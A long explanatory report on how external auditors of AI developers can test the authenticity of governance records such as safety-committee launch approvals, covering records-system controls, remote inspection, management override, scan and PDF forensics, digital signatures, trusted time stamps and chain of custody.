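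The trial may not have been fully independent either. An article on Rand Water's archives by Mohlabi, Ferreira and colleagues lists Rand Water e-mail addresses for J. A. Ferreira and L. Maraba, and the InterPARES team included a Jannie Ferreira and a Lesetja Maraba. If these are the same people, Rand Water employees helped develop the checklist that the team then tried out there. That would be a reasonable way to develop a first draft, but a poor test of whether the checklist detects false records.

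Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the threshold since then. *Authentication* (2019), a book chapter that presents the framework again, says it can be applied wherever people need to rely on records as accurate and authentic, but the chapter's summary mentions no new trial. Mosweu and Ngoepe's 2020 framework for Botswana also emphasizes metadata and system controls, but they derived it from a literature review. *Trustworthiness of digital records in government accounting system* (Mosweu and Ngoepe, 2021) describes how records managers, auditors and IT specialists evaluate authenticity differently, which is a reason to doubt that two assessors would fill in the form the same way.

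### The same memo in two places

If the developer keeps the memo in a controlled records system, an auditor following the tree begins with the controls. In this example, only the committee's secretary can file minutes, a filed document is locked, and the audit trail goes back to January. A sample of other records from March shows that these rules worked in practice. The auditor could stop there and presume that the memo is authentic. But because the whole finding depends on this approval, it is worth also opening the memo's profile, history and links, which might take half an hour.

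That work would establish that the memo existed by 10 March, that the secretary's account filed it, and that its text has not changed since. The memo's content could still be false. The approval could also have been withdrawn later, so the auditor would have to search the same group of records for an entry withdrawing it.

Now suppose the memo is a word-processor file on a shared drive. Thirty employees can open and save it, and there is no record of who did. The file's properties give an author and a creation date, but copying the file or changing a computer's clock can change that date. The tree leads directly to the substantive test, where most of the answers are "no". The auditor should conclude that the evidence does not establish when somebody wrote the memo. The scoring rule would instead classify the memo as inauthentic, which is a much stronger claim and may well be false.

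A wiki or a chat tool also counts as informal unless the company has configured it for records management, but this classification seems too crude. Many wikis keep every version of a page with the time and the editor's name. If the committee's chair posted the decision in a chat channel on 9 March and two colleagues replied within minutes, the exchange may be better evidence of the date than a memo filed a day later. But a user may be able to edit or delete a message, and an administrator may have set the tool to erase old ones. An auditor can therefore test who can edit records in the particular tool, whether edits leave a trace, and how long the history is kept. An AI developer's engineers probably settle many questions in such tools, so an auditor who dismissed them all would have very little evidence left.

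### Inspecting the system over a screen share

Most of these checks can be done remotely. International guidelines for auditing management systems have included provisions on remote audits since 2018, according to Engineering News' *Remote health and safety audits gaining traction*. In the simplest arrangement, an employee of the developer shares a screen on a video call while the auditor gives directions.

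The auditor should choose the record during the call. If the developer learns a week ahead that the auditor will look at the March approval, it has time to alter the records. A request to list every launch of the year and open the fourth is harder to prepare for. The auditor can then ask the developer's employee to sort the register by protocol number and show the entries on either side of the chosen record, which would expose a gap in the numbers or a date out of order.

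Next, the auditor asks for the version history and opens the earliest and latest versions. If someone edited the memo after 9 March, the employee can display the two versions side by side. The auditor then follows the memo's links to the agenda, the test report and the launch request, and checks that their dates and version numbers agree. If a link is missing, the auditor asks about it immediately, before staff have time to agree on an answer.

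The employee should also display the list of people with administrator rights, and the auditor should ask what those rights allow, including whether an administrator can edit a locked document, delete a version or switch off the audit trail. A demonstration is better than a verbal answer. The employee can create a dummy record, lock it and ask an administrator to change it while the auditor watches whether the system allows the change and records the attempt in the audit trail.

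During a screen share, the developer still controls what the auditor sees. The employee might be logged in to a copy of the system prepared for the audit, or might use an account without access to certain folders. The auditor can ask to see the system's address and the account's permissions, and can search for a document known from another source to exist. These precautions make deception take more work, but a determined group of managers could probably still arrange it.

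It is better for auditors to have direct access to the system that holds the records. In 2017 the Auditor-General of South Africa tried out remote auditing on Rand Water, a utility. The auditors had full remote access to its records management system and could find the supporting evidence themselves. Mosweu and Ngoepe, who describe the trial, say this is feasible only where an organisation has both a business system and a system for managing its documents. A developer that considers full access too risky could offer a read-only account limited to governance records.

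The auditor also needs to know what to look for. RIMPA (2026), an association of records managers, warns that an auditor without specialist knowledge may competently review a management system's structure but miss its record-keeping risk. Ngoepe and Mukwevho suggest training auditors or adding records managers to the audit team. In an audit of an AI developer, those records managers would have to come from outside the company.

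### When managers override the controls

System controls work well against a secretary who tries to rewrite the minutes, but much less well against the managers to whom the system's administrators report. Auditors call it management override when managers use their authority to set aside controls that apply to everyone else. Ngoepe and Mukwevho designed their framework for routine audits of public bodies and excluded forensic audits, which is probably why the decision tree has no separate branch for this threat.

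Suppose the head of operations tells an administrator to replace the memo and remove the entry from the audit trail. If administrators can write to the trail, the auditor may find nothing wrong, because the controls will pass every test and the altered memo will be presumed authentic. A false record in a trusted system can therefore be more dangerous than one on a shared drive, where the auditor would have been suspicious.

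Some arrangements make it harder for managers to falsify records. The framework calls for a separation of roles, so that the person who approves releases does not also control the log. Mosweu and Ngoepe include software that monitors system administrators among the technical signs of authenticity. Both measures help only if the managers cannot command everyone involved. Sending a copy of the register and the audit trail to an outside custodian every night offers stronger protection, because if managers later change the original, it will no longer match the copy. Tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable, serve the same purpose. But an outside copy does not protect against falsification that happened before it was made, and a developer that sets up this arrangement in December cannot use it to support a memo from March.

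Managers may be able to mislead people without altering any record. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (Exame, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

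This is one witness's account of a disputed period, but it illustrates a kind of override that a document system cannot reveal. If a model never goes to the board, there is no false approval to find. An auditor who tests every memo in the approvals folder will conclude that the process works, because launches without an approval aren't in the folder. The auditor can find those launches by starting with a list of every model that outsiders were able to use and looking for the approval of each.

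That list must cover limited tests as well as public launches. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft's Bing search engine had used the unreleased GPT-4 in a 2022 test in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. They wrote that Microsoft first denied this, then reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. An auditor who compared the approval date only with GPT-4's public release date would have missed the earlier use.

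Even people with formal authority over a company may be unable to verify what its managers tell them. Silicon UK reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, and that the board could hardly have known how well those processes were working. A remote auditor usually has less authority and less time than a director.

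Testing the system is still worthwhile because, if the controls hold, the auditor can largely rule out careless employees and most individuals acting alone. That leaves a few administrators and the managers who can give them orders. For a decision as important as a launch approval, the auditor should look for evidence outside those people's control.

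## Examining scanned copies and document files for alteration

Developers often send documents to an auditor without giving access to the systems that hold them. The auditor then has only the file to examine, and how much they can learn from it depends largely on whether it is the file the author worked in or an image of a paper copy.

### What a scan leaves out, and what it adds

A scan of a safety committee's memo loses the physical traces on the paper and the metadata of the word-processor file. The PDF's metadata describe only the scan, and the "creator" field often contains the model of the office printer used to make it.

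Scanning also introduces things that were not on the page. The software may straighten the image, sharpen the letters and whiten the background. Many scanners also recognise the text and store it, with mistakes, in an invisible layer. Some compression methods store one picture of a letter and reuse it wherever a similar shape occurs, so a scan of an unaltered page may contain dozens of identical images of the same letter and occasionally a wrong digit.

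A dishonest employee can also change the paper document before scanning it. If someone replaces the memo's second page and scans it with the genuine first page, examining the image won't reveal the swap, because nobody altered the image. Ngoepe and Mukwevho point out that ISA 500, the auditing standard on evidence, ranks originals above photocopies and digitised records.

### Controls that make a scan more trustworthy

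An auditor who cannot handle the paper can at least ask how the developer scanned it. Ngoepe and Mukwevho include several scanning controls in their checklist for South African public auditors:

- The organisation has a written scanning procedure.
- A log records each batch, the number of pages, the operator or workstation, and the approval of the quality check.
- Staff check the image quality and the scanner's performance, and rescan pages where necessary.
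- Nobody processes the image after the scanner has created it, if any loss of information would matter.
- Staff destroy no originals until they have stored the images and backed them up.

In the invented case, page counts can help the auditor check whether the loose signature page was scanned with the two-page memo. If the log shows one batch of three pages, they were scanned together. If it shows a batch of two pages in March and a single page in April, the auditor should ask why. But the auditor cannot tell from a page count whether someone swapped one page for another.

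The checklist also lists documents whose originals an organisation may need to keep for longer. They include papers that scan badly, papers with handwritten changes, documents involved in a dispute or suspected fraud, and high-value documents, such as the signed original of a large contract. An AI developer should treat a signed launch approval as high-value.

Certification adds a named person who vouches for the copy. Under South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002, a printout of an electronic document counts as a certified copy if someone certifies it as a true reproduction. An electronic copy of a paper document counts if someone certifies it as true and confirms this with an advanced electronic signature, which the Act presumes valid until someone proves otherwise.

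Another section of the Act lets an officer of the organisation certify a copy of its own electronic business records. Courts must then admit the copy as evidence, and it proves the facts it contains unless someone rebuts them. An auditor should be stricter, because the certifying officer may report to the managers whose conduct is in question. Even an honest certificate shows only that the copy matched the paper on the day of certification, not whether the paper itself was backdated.

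A certificate from an outside notary or lawyer who has handled the original would be better evidence, especially if it covers more than the text. The auditor could ask the certifier to state the number of pages, whether the signatures are in ink, and whether the staple holes in the signature page line up with those in the memo.

### Examining the file in order

The auditor should first request the native file, which is the file in the format the author wrote it in. For the memo, this is the word-processor document, which may contain comments, tracked changes and editors' names that are lost when someone prints it or converts it to PDF. If the developer says no such file exists, the auditor should ask where the memo was typed. People delete drafts, so a missing native file does not prove forgery, but it leaves the auditor with much less to examine.

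The auditor then compares the metadata with the document's claimed history. It helps if the developer first writes down who drafted the document and on which computer, who signed it, and who scanned it and when. A mismatch, such as in the creation date, would then contradict a specific statement. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch because users can edit most metadata. The version history in a well-controlled records system is much harder to change.

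If an examiner has only a PDF, its internal structure may still help show whether it was altered. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (2025) explains that a PDF has a header, a body containing the page's text, images and other objects, a table for locating those objects, and a trailer. Some programs save a change as an incremental update, which adds new sections to the end of the file and leaves the old content in place. The examiner can then often recover the earlier version and see exactly what changed. But if a program has rewritten the whole file, the earlier version is gone, so a file with a single revision may still have been edited many times.

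Fonts and embedded objects can reveal more local changes. A replaced date may use a different font from the rest of its line, or a white box may cover original words that are still in the file. The examiner can also compare the text stored in the file with what text-recognition software reads from the visible page. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (2026) describes a program that checks metadata, structure, fonts, images, overlays and recognised text, then combines the results into a weighted risk score. Its developers tried it on real medical certificates for sick leave. These certificates probably resemble each other far more than a company's memos do, so the weights may not suit an audit. The separate findings would be more useful to an auditor than the combined score.

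In a scan, the examiner looks for parts that do not match the rest. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and rounds off the detail in each, so a pasted word may show signs of a different compression history. The faint grain that a scanner leaves across a page may be missing from one line. Two regions may also be identical when they should differ. *Remote audit is here to stay* (2021), from the accounting network Kreston, mentions copying signatures from one document to another as a simple form of digital deception. Nobody signs exactly the same way twice, so two signatures that match in every detail almost certainly come from one image.

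These checks can show that part of an image has a different history from the rest, but not who changed it or why. They also depend on the scan's quality. Heavy compression can erase traces of alteration, so a clean result doesn't show that the page is genuine.

The last step is to check the content against what was true at the time. The memo might give the chair a job title that the company created in April, use a template from May, or call a model by a name that marketing chose a week after the meeting. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) uses the term "semantic forgeries" for such documents, which look perfect but contain logical inconsistencies. This check works even on a poor scan and can expose a page that someone replaced before scanning, but it will fail against a forger who knows the company's history well.

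### Traces with ordinary causes

Most of these signs also occur in genuine documents, because office software constantly copies, converts and compresses files.

| Trace | Possible alteration | Ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| The file's creation date is later than the date on the document | Someone backdated it | Someone copied, converted or scanned it later |
| A PDF contains an appended revision | Someone changed the text after approval | Someone added a comment or a signature, or filled in a form |
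| One line contains a second font | Someone replaced a word | The converter lacked the original font and used another |
| A box covers part of the text | Someone hid or replaced the words | The legal department removed confidential details |
| Part of the page has different compression or noise | Someone pasted it in | An employee inserted a logo, or merged pages from two scanners |
| Two signatures are identical | Someone copied a signature | The signatory uses a stored image |

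Re-saving affects automated tools as well as human examiners. E-mail and chat programs may compress an image again, and a detector trained on one set of compression settings may then make mistakes. *DocQT* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by using a wider variety of JPEG settings.

An auditor can test a developer's ordinary explanation for an apparent sign of alteration. If the developer says its PDF converter added a second font, an employee can convert a non-sensitive document with the same program during a call and send the files from before and after conversion. The explanation is plausible if the same fonts appear, but if they don't, the auditor has more reason for doubt than the second font alone provided.

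### How well people spot altered documents

Experienced readers may miss alterations even when a file contains evidence of them. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave 134 forged PDFs to three people who had worked in loan processing or underwriting, without telling them the files were forged. The researchers had used AI agents to replace the account holder's identity in 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips and tax forms. The layouts and amounts stayed the same, but some account and taxpayer numbers no longer agreed, and the researchers deliberately left these errors in.

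The reviewers returned 132 judgements, but they gave a reason that matched an actual edit in only 14 (10.6%). All 14 reasons were about inconsistent numbers. The reviewers also complained about odd backgrounds and cropped-looking transactions on seven statements, but the genuine statements had the same layout and shading.

The reviewers noticed an edit in 9 of 23 judgements when the contradiction was inside one file, but in only 5 of 78 when they had to compare two files. When the numbers were consistent, they noticed no edits in 31 attempts. An audit team could use software to extract every name, date and version number from the developer's documents and list the disagreements, which would cover the comparisons the reviewers mostly missed.

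The study is small, and each reviewer received only $25 or $30 for a package of more than 40 files. An auditor with more time and a specific doubt would probably do better. The reviewers saw no genuine files, so the study could not measure how often they would have raised a false alarm.

False alarms can be very common. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), participants wrongly judged real receipts and lists to be synthetic in 51.3% of cases. They often cited creases, blurred areas or warped edges, which are normal on thermal paper. An auditor who has just read about AI forgery may make the same mistake with a crumpled signature page.

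Accountants now have to consider receipts that an AI system generated from scratch. One expert in *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt*, from ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, has yet to see one that would "genuinely fool me", but this is weak reassurance because people do not usually find out about the forgeries that fooled them. The article's advice to give reviewers time to question what they see is sounder. Reviewers should also add up the figures, because a generated receipt can look right and still have a total that does not match its items.

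### How well software detects them

Researchers measure detection software in two main ways. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered item than to a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The F1 score measures how well a detector marks the altered area at a fixed cut-off. It combines precision *P*, the share of marked pixels that someone really altered, with recall *R*, the share of altered pixels that the detector marks:

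F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on eight datasets without adapting them to the documents. One detector scored an F1 of 0.914 on test images from DocTamper, the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.045 on unfamiliar receipts. TruFor, which was trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.664 on the same receipts. No detector reached even 0.3 on at least six of the eight datasets.

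The choice of threshold explains part of this failure. Many detectors ranked altered pixels above genuine ones fairly well but scored almost all of them below the usual threshold of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the alterations, which cover 0.27% to 4.17% of a document image, compared with 10% to 30% in typical photograph datasets. Choosing a new threshold from ten sample images raised one detector's F1 from 0.104 to 0.255 but made the results worse for some others. The sample images also contained known alterations, and an auditor will rarely have ten known forgeries from the developer under audit.

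AI editing makes detection harder still. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on 4,061 receipts and forms in which AI tools had changed a single field, usually a number. TruFor's AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.96 on an older set of photographs. The detector trained on DocTamper fell from 0.98 on its own test set to 0.563, and GPT-4o, a general AI model, scored 0.509, close to guessing. Their conclusion that automated detectors cannot distinguish AI-forged values from real ones is too strong, since TruFor scored well above chance and newer general models may do better. But none of the three detectors did well enough to be relied on alone.

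Simiao Ren, who works for the detection company Scam.ai, is an author of the loan-review experiment and both tests of software. Scam.ai has a commercial interest in showing that people and existing tools perform poorly, so independent replication would be valuable.

Some newer methods look more promising. *Open-Set Visual Text Forensics via Sparse-Constraint Rectified Flow* (2026) describes a detector trained only on genuine images, and its developers report accurate results on kinds of editing it was not trained on. According to the dataset summary in *RiSE* (2026), one of their main tests, OSTF, consists of photographs of text in natural scenes, so the result may not carry over to scanned memos.

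Auditors also need to know how often a detector flags a genuine document, and the benchmarks provide little information about this. DocTamper, the most widely used dataset, contains no unaltered images, according to *ForensicHub* (2025). Zhao and colleagues left genuine images out of their pixel scores and postponed tests of whole documents. The collection in *TextShield-R1* (2026) is better suited, with 45,971 fake and 45,514 real images and three editing methods that appear only in the test. Even so, an audit team should measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector on scans that the developer's staff made while the team watched.

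### What a flag justifies

The false-alarm rate matters so much because most documents in an audit are probably genuine. Consider an invented set of 200 documents, of which 4 are forged. The detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents, so the expected numbers are:

- forged documents flagged: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
- genuine documents flagged: 196 × 0.05 = 9.8
- share of flagged documents that are forged: 3.6 / 13.4 ≈ 27%

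The detector flags about 13 documents, and nearly three-quarters of them are genuine. About 65% of the flagged documents would be forged if the false-alarm rate were 1%, but only about 8% if it were 20%. An auditor who does not know the false-alarm rate cannot tell how likely a flagged document is to be forged.

An unflagged document is not certain to be genuine either. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the four forgeries is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%. If the missed document is the launch approval, the audit may reach the wrong conclusion even though the detector performed at its stated accuracy.

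A second check can make a flag much more informative. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 87% of the documents that fail both will be forged. Two image detectors are unlikely to make independent errors, because one badly compressed scan can mislead both. Comparing the memo's dates and version numbers with those in the test report is a better second check, because compression doesn't affect whether they agree.

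A flag alone justifies more work on the document, but not an accusation or a statement in the audit report that the document is forged. The auditor should request the native file and the paper original, ask how staff produced the copy, and look at other documents from the same source. If the developer cannot provide anything better than the flagged scan, the auditor should not rely on it for an important finding. Even if the detector had not flagged the scan, it would not be enough to support such a finding, because someone may have changed the memo's second page before it was scanned.

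## Signatures, time stamps and the handover of files

If someone signed a file digitally, or recorded its hash, an auditor can check whether even one character has changed since then. This check is much more conclusive than a forensic examination of a scan. But whether a signature also shows who signed depends on the kind of signature, because people use the word for three different things.

### Three things called a signature

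A scanned or inserted image of a handwritten signature is tied to the document's text only by its position on the page, and anyone who has an old letter from the committee's chair can copy it. *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues, 2019), a study of PDF signatures, excludes such images because they are trivial to forge.

To sign through a service such as DocuSign, the signatory typically opens the document from an e-mailed link and clicks a button, and the service records the account and the time. Many services then seal the finished PDF with their own key. The seal identifies only the service, so the auditor needs the service's log to learn which account clicked.

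A digital signature is a value that software computes from a file and a private key that only the signer should be able to use.

| Kind of signature | What links it to a person | What links it to the text | How someone can misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of handwriting | Its resemblance to the person's usual signature | Its position on the page | An employee pastes in an image from another document |
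| Click in a signing service | A login or access to a mailbox | The service's log and its seal on the file | An assistant who knows the password, or an AI agent in a logged-in browser, clicks for the signatory |
| Digital signature | A private key, and a certificate that names its holder | A calculation over the signed bytes | A thief uses a stolen key, or a colleague uses a smart card left in its reader |

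The EU's eIDAS Regulation (current text on EUR-Lex) allows approved providers to manage a signatory's private key. The signatory may then only have to tap a button on a phone to make a digital signature with their own key. An auditor should therefore ask who holds the key and what the signatory had to do to use it.

### How hashes and digital signatures work

A hash function *H* turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different hash.

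It must also be practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 no longer meet this condition, and in 2017 researchers published two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. An engineer who prepared such a pair could let the auditor record the hash of one file and later deliver the other. The auditor should insist on SHA-256 or another function without known weaknesses of this kind.

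Anyone can compute a hash, so an engineer who edits an evaluation log can compute a new one. A hash protects the log only if someone outside the engineer's control has kept the original hash. A digital signature solves this problem because creating one requires a secret, the private key.

To sign a memo *m*, the chair's software does the following:

1. It computes the hash, *h* = *H*(*m*).
2. It computes the signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *h*).
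3. It stores *s* in the file, usually with a certificate that contains the chair's public key.

The auditor receives a memo *m*′, which may or may not be the same, and verifies it:

1. The auditor's software computes *h*′ = *H*(*m*′).
2. It runs Verify(public key, *h*′, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* from the same hash.

In RSA, a widely used method, the signer computes *s* = *h*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*, where "mod *n*" is the remainder after division by *n*. The verifier checks that *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* = *h*′. The numbers *n* and *e* are public, and *d* is secret.

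In a small example, *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and the memo's hash is 4. The signature is 4<sup>7</sup> mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16. The auditor computes 16<sup>3</sup> mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has edited the memo and its hash is now 5, the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out *d*. In real use, *n* has more than 600 digits and nobody knows a practical way to factor it. The software also puts the hash into a fixed format before signing it.

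### Validating a signature

The calculation shows that a particular key was used to sign a particular text. To link the key to a person, the auditor needs the certificate, a signed statement in which a certificate authority declares that the public key belongs to, say, the committee's chair. Another authority may have signed the first one's certificate, and so on up to a root authority that the auditor's software already trusts.

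Mladenov and colleagues note that PDF viewers come with a list of trusted certificate authorities, and that companies can add an internal one. If the developer runs the authority, its administrators can issue a certificate in the name of any committee member. The auditor should therefore find out who issued a certificate before relying on it, since one from an internal authority gives little protection against managers who act together.

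The certificate must also have been valid when the person signed. Certificates expire, and an authority revokes one early if, for example, someone has stolen the key. Under the original 2014 text of eIDAS on EUR-Lex, providers of qualified certificates, the most strictly regulated kind, must publish a revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request. The revocation takes effect on publication, so a thief could make signatures that pass validation until the owner notices the theft and the provider publishes the revocation. An auditor who checks a March signature in December will see any revocation published since, and can ask when the owner lost control of the key.

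*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1945* sets rules for validating qualified signatures. Information about whether the signer's certificate has been revoked must be no more than 24 hours old. If one of the required technical checks fails, the result is "indeterminate", meaning the software cannot confirm that the signature is qualified. Auditors would do well to use the same word, because a failed check may only mean that a certificate is missing from the file.

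#### Content added after signing

The signature in a PDF is part of the file it protects and cannot cover itself, so the file lists the ranges of bytes that the signature covers. Suppose a memo has 50,000 bytes when it is signed, and the signature covers the first 30,000 and the last 12,000. The 8,000 bytes in between contain the signature. If the file now has 53,000 bytes, someone has added 3,000 bytes since the signing.

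Content added to a file after a signature may be innocent. When three committee members sign one after another, each signature adds an update to the end of the file, and only the third signature covers the whole file. The auditor should extract the version that each person signed and compare the visible text of the three versions.

Software that validates PDFs has often failed to notice additions that weren't innocent. Mladenov and colleagues found three kinds of attack that need a signed PDF but not the signer's key:

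- The attacker corrupts the data that the viewer needs for the check, and the viewer shows the signature as valid instead of reporting an error.
- The attacker appends new content to the file and disguises it so that the viewer does not report a change.
- The attacker moves the signed content elsewhere in the file and puts new content in its place.

At least one attack worked on 21 of 22 desktop viewers, including Adobe's, and on six of eight online validation services. (Ruhr University Bochum, where most of the researchers worked, reports five services.) In one demonstration, the researchers changed the amount due on a signed invoice into a refund of one trillion dollars. They suggest that the attacks worked because there was no standard procedure for verifying PDF signatures, so every software company had to invent its own. They designed a standard procedure, sent it to the companies and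 helped them fix the faults.

The Chair of Network and Data Security (2020), a research group at the same university, describes later attacks called "shadow attacks". The attacker hides content in a PDF before an honest person signs it, then reveals the content after the signing through changes that the PDF format permits. Fifteen of the 27 viewers the group tested were vulnerable. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* explains that these attacks are harder to spot than the earlier ones because they use well-formed updates, for instance to overwrite an object already in the file, while most of the earlier attacks relied on malformed updates.

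Shadow attacks are well suited to audits because the person who prepares a document is often not the one who signs it. An assistant could draft a memo that approves a limited test, hide a second version that approves a public launch, and switch the two after the chair has signed.

A signed PDF can also change what it displays without being edited. *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* (2012) notes that a file can contain code that alters the visible text, for example to update a price with the latest exchange rate. The signature remains valid because the file's bytes stay the same. Auditors can avoid this problem by asking the developer to sign documents in a format that forbids such code, like the archival format PDF/A.

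The published figures describe software from 2019 and 2020, and an up-to-date viewer should do better. It is still sensible to validate important files with two unrelated programs, keep both reports, and switch off active content. If one viewer shows a signature as valid, that is weak evidence unless someone has looked at the version that the chair signed.

### Time stamps from a third party

The signing time in a digital signature, like a file's creation date, often comes from the user's own computer, so a signer can falsify it by changing the clock. An assistant with the chair's smart card could set a computer's clock back from April to 9 March and sign a new memo. The signature would pass every check described so far if the certificate was already valid on that date.

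A trusted time stamp prevents this by having an outside organisation, a time-stamping authority, sign the hash together with the current time. The usual method is RFC 3161, an internet standard by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. It works like this:

1. The developer's software sends the authority a hash of the file, normally with a large random number.
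2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs the result, which is called a token.
3. The software checks the authority's signature, and checks that the token contains the same hash and random number.

The time-stamping authority never sees the file, so a developer can obtain time stamps even for its most confidential records. The software can also send a hash of the chair's signature instead of a hash of the memo. The token then shows that the signature existed by a certain time. If the certificate authority revokes the chair's certificate in June, the auditor can still accept a signature with a token from March, unless a thief already had the chair's signing key by March.

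Tokens can sometimes also show which of two events came first. A token may include the accuracy of its time, and unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, the times on two tokens must differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. Suppose the token for the test results is marked 14:03:10, accurate to 2 seconds, and the token for the approval is marked 14:03:12, accurate to 1 second. The times differ by only 2 seconds and the accuracies add up to 3, so the auditor cannot tell whether the committee approved the model before or after the results were final.

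A time stamp gives only the latest date on which a file could have been made. A token from 10 March shows that the memo existed by then, but it could be a year older. The token also does not show whether other files exist. A secretary could obtain tokens in March for a memo approving the launch and another rejecting it, then in December show the auditor whichever suits the company. The tokens do not name the person who requested them, and the authority has seen only hashes, so it could not easily reveal that the second memo exists.

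In their standard, Adams and colleagues allow an organisation to run its own time-stamping authority for internal purposes. An auditor should give tokens from the developer's own authority little weight, because its administrators might be able to backdate them. If someone steals an independent authority's key, nobody can trust a token made with that key without further evidence. Adams and colleagues suggest keeping a log of all genuine tokens or getting tokens from two authorities for the same file. Every key also has a limited life, so a company that wants to rely on a token for many years should have it time-stamped again before the key becomes too weak.

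### What the law presumes

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, an electronic signature may not be rejected as evidence solely because it is electronic, even if it is just a pasted image of a handwritten signature. An advanced signature must identify the signatory, give a high level of confidence that only they control it, and reveal any later change to the text. A qualified signature is an advanced one that also uses a qualified certificate and a certified device, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

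Under eIDAS, a qualified seal, which a company uses instead of a person's signature, creates a presumption that the data are intact and come from that company. A qualified time stamp creates a presumption that its date and time are accurate. eIDAS sets out no such presumption for a qualified signature, so what a court presumes from one depends partly on how national law treats handwritten signatures.

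The United States has no such ranking. Mladenov and colleagues mention the federal ESIGN Act of 2000, which ensures the validity of electronic signatures in interstate and foreign commerce. The Act covers any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intention of signing, so a click can count as much as a digital signature. Nearly all states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a party can use any kind of evidence to prove that a particular person signed, including evidence of how well a security procedure worked. Neither law presumes that a particular technology proves who signed.

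South Africa gives the strongest presumption of the three. Where a law requires a signature without specifying the type, only an advanced electronic signature meets the requirement. The statute in the World Bank's *South Africa Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2024) defines this as a signature from a process that a national authority has accredited. Such a signature is presumed valid and properly applied unless someone proves otherwise. Ngoepe and Mukwevho include a legal analysis concluding that the burden of proof in an audit therefore falls on the auditors.

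That conclusion is right about disputes over whether the signature is valid, but the presumption doesn't cover the truth of the memo. An auditor who doubts the memo can decline to rely on it without proving anything in court. No comparable presumption exists in the United States, so an auditor of an American developer has to judge the evidence directly.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid digital signature does not show that the person had authority to sign. Suppose that three people signed the memo on 9 March as members of the five-person committee, but one of them had left the committee on 1 March. All three signatures are valid, but only two count, so the memo lacks the required majority. To discover this, the auditor needs the committee's rules and a list of its members on the date of signing, and a certificate rarely contains either.

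The signature also does not show that anyone read the text. A signing service's log may show that a member approved a 60-page test report nine seconds after opening it. But if another member kept the report open for an hour, the log cannot show whether they were reading it.

A signature is also no evidence that the contents are true, so the auditor still has to compare the memo's claims with the test results.

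### From the developer's system to the audit file

A signature or time stamp protects a record wherever it goes, but most of an AI developer's records have neither. For those, the auditor has to protect the file from the moment of delivery and document a chain of custody, which shows who held the file, when, and what they did to it.

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, gives guidelines for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. It requires that an outsider can examine what the handlers did, that the handlers can justify their choices, and that the same steps produce the same result. The custody record should include a unique identifier for the evidence, who had access to it, when, where and why, and any unavoidable change to it, with the name of the person responsible for that change.

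The standard is written mainly for cases in which a trained person secures a computer or copies its data at the scene. In a remote audit, an employee of the audited company copies the data. The auditor can partly make up for this by watching the export on a shared screen and choosing the search terms and dates during the call. The table shows such a handover for the evaluation log from the invented case.

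| Time (UTC) | Person | Action | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December, 14:02 | Engineer, with auditor A watching | Exports all test runs from 1 to 12 March | Both record the hash on the call |
| 8 December, 14:20 | Engineer | Sends the file over an encrypted connection | None |
| 8 December, 14:31 | Auditor A | Receives the file | Same as on the call |
| 8 December, 14:40 | Auditor A | Saves a master copy on read-only storage and makes a working copy | Same for both copies |
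| 10 December, 09:15 | Auditor B | Converts the working copy to a spreadsheet | Records a new hash for the spreadsheet |
| 15 December, 11:00 | Auditor B | Checks a score against the master copy before quoting it | Master copy unchanged |

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the log in transit, and the comparison at 14:31 shows that the auditor received the file the engineer exported. Read-only storage protects the master copy from the auditors' own mistakes, and working on copies prevents a bad spreadsheet formula from damaging it. The storage system should log every access automatically, since people forget to fill in forms.

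The two sides should compare all 64 characters of the hash. The first eight have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone with an ordinary computer could fairly quickly try harmless variations of an altered file until one matched. The export should also cover a fixed period, because a log that is still growing will have a different hash the next day even if no one has tampered with it.

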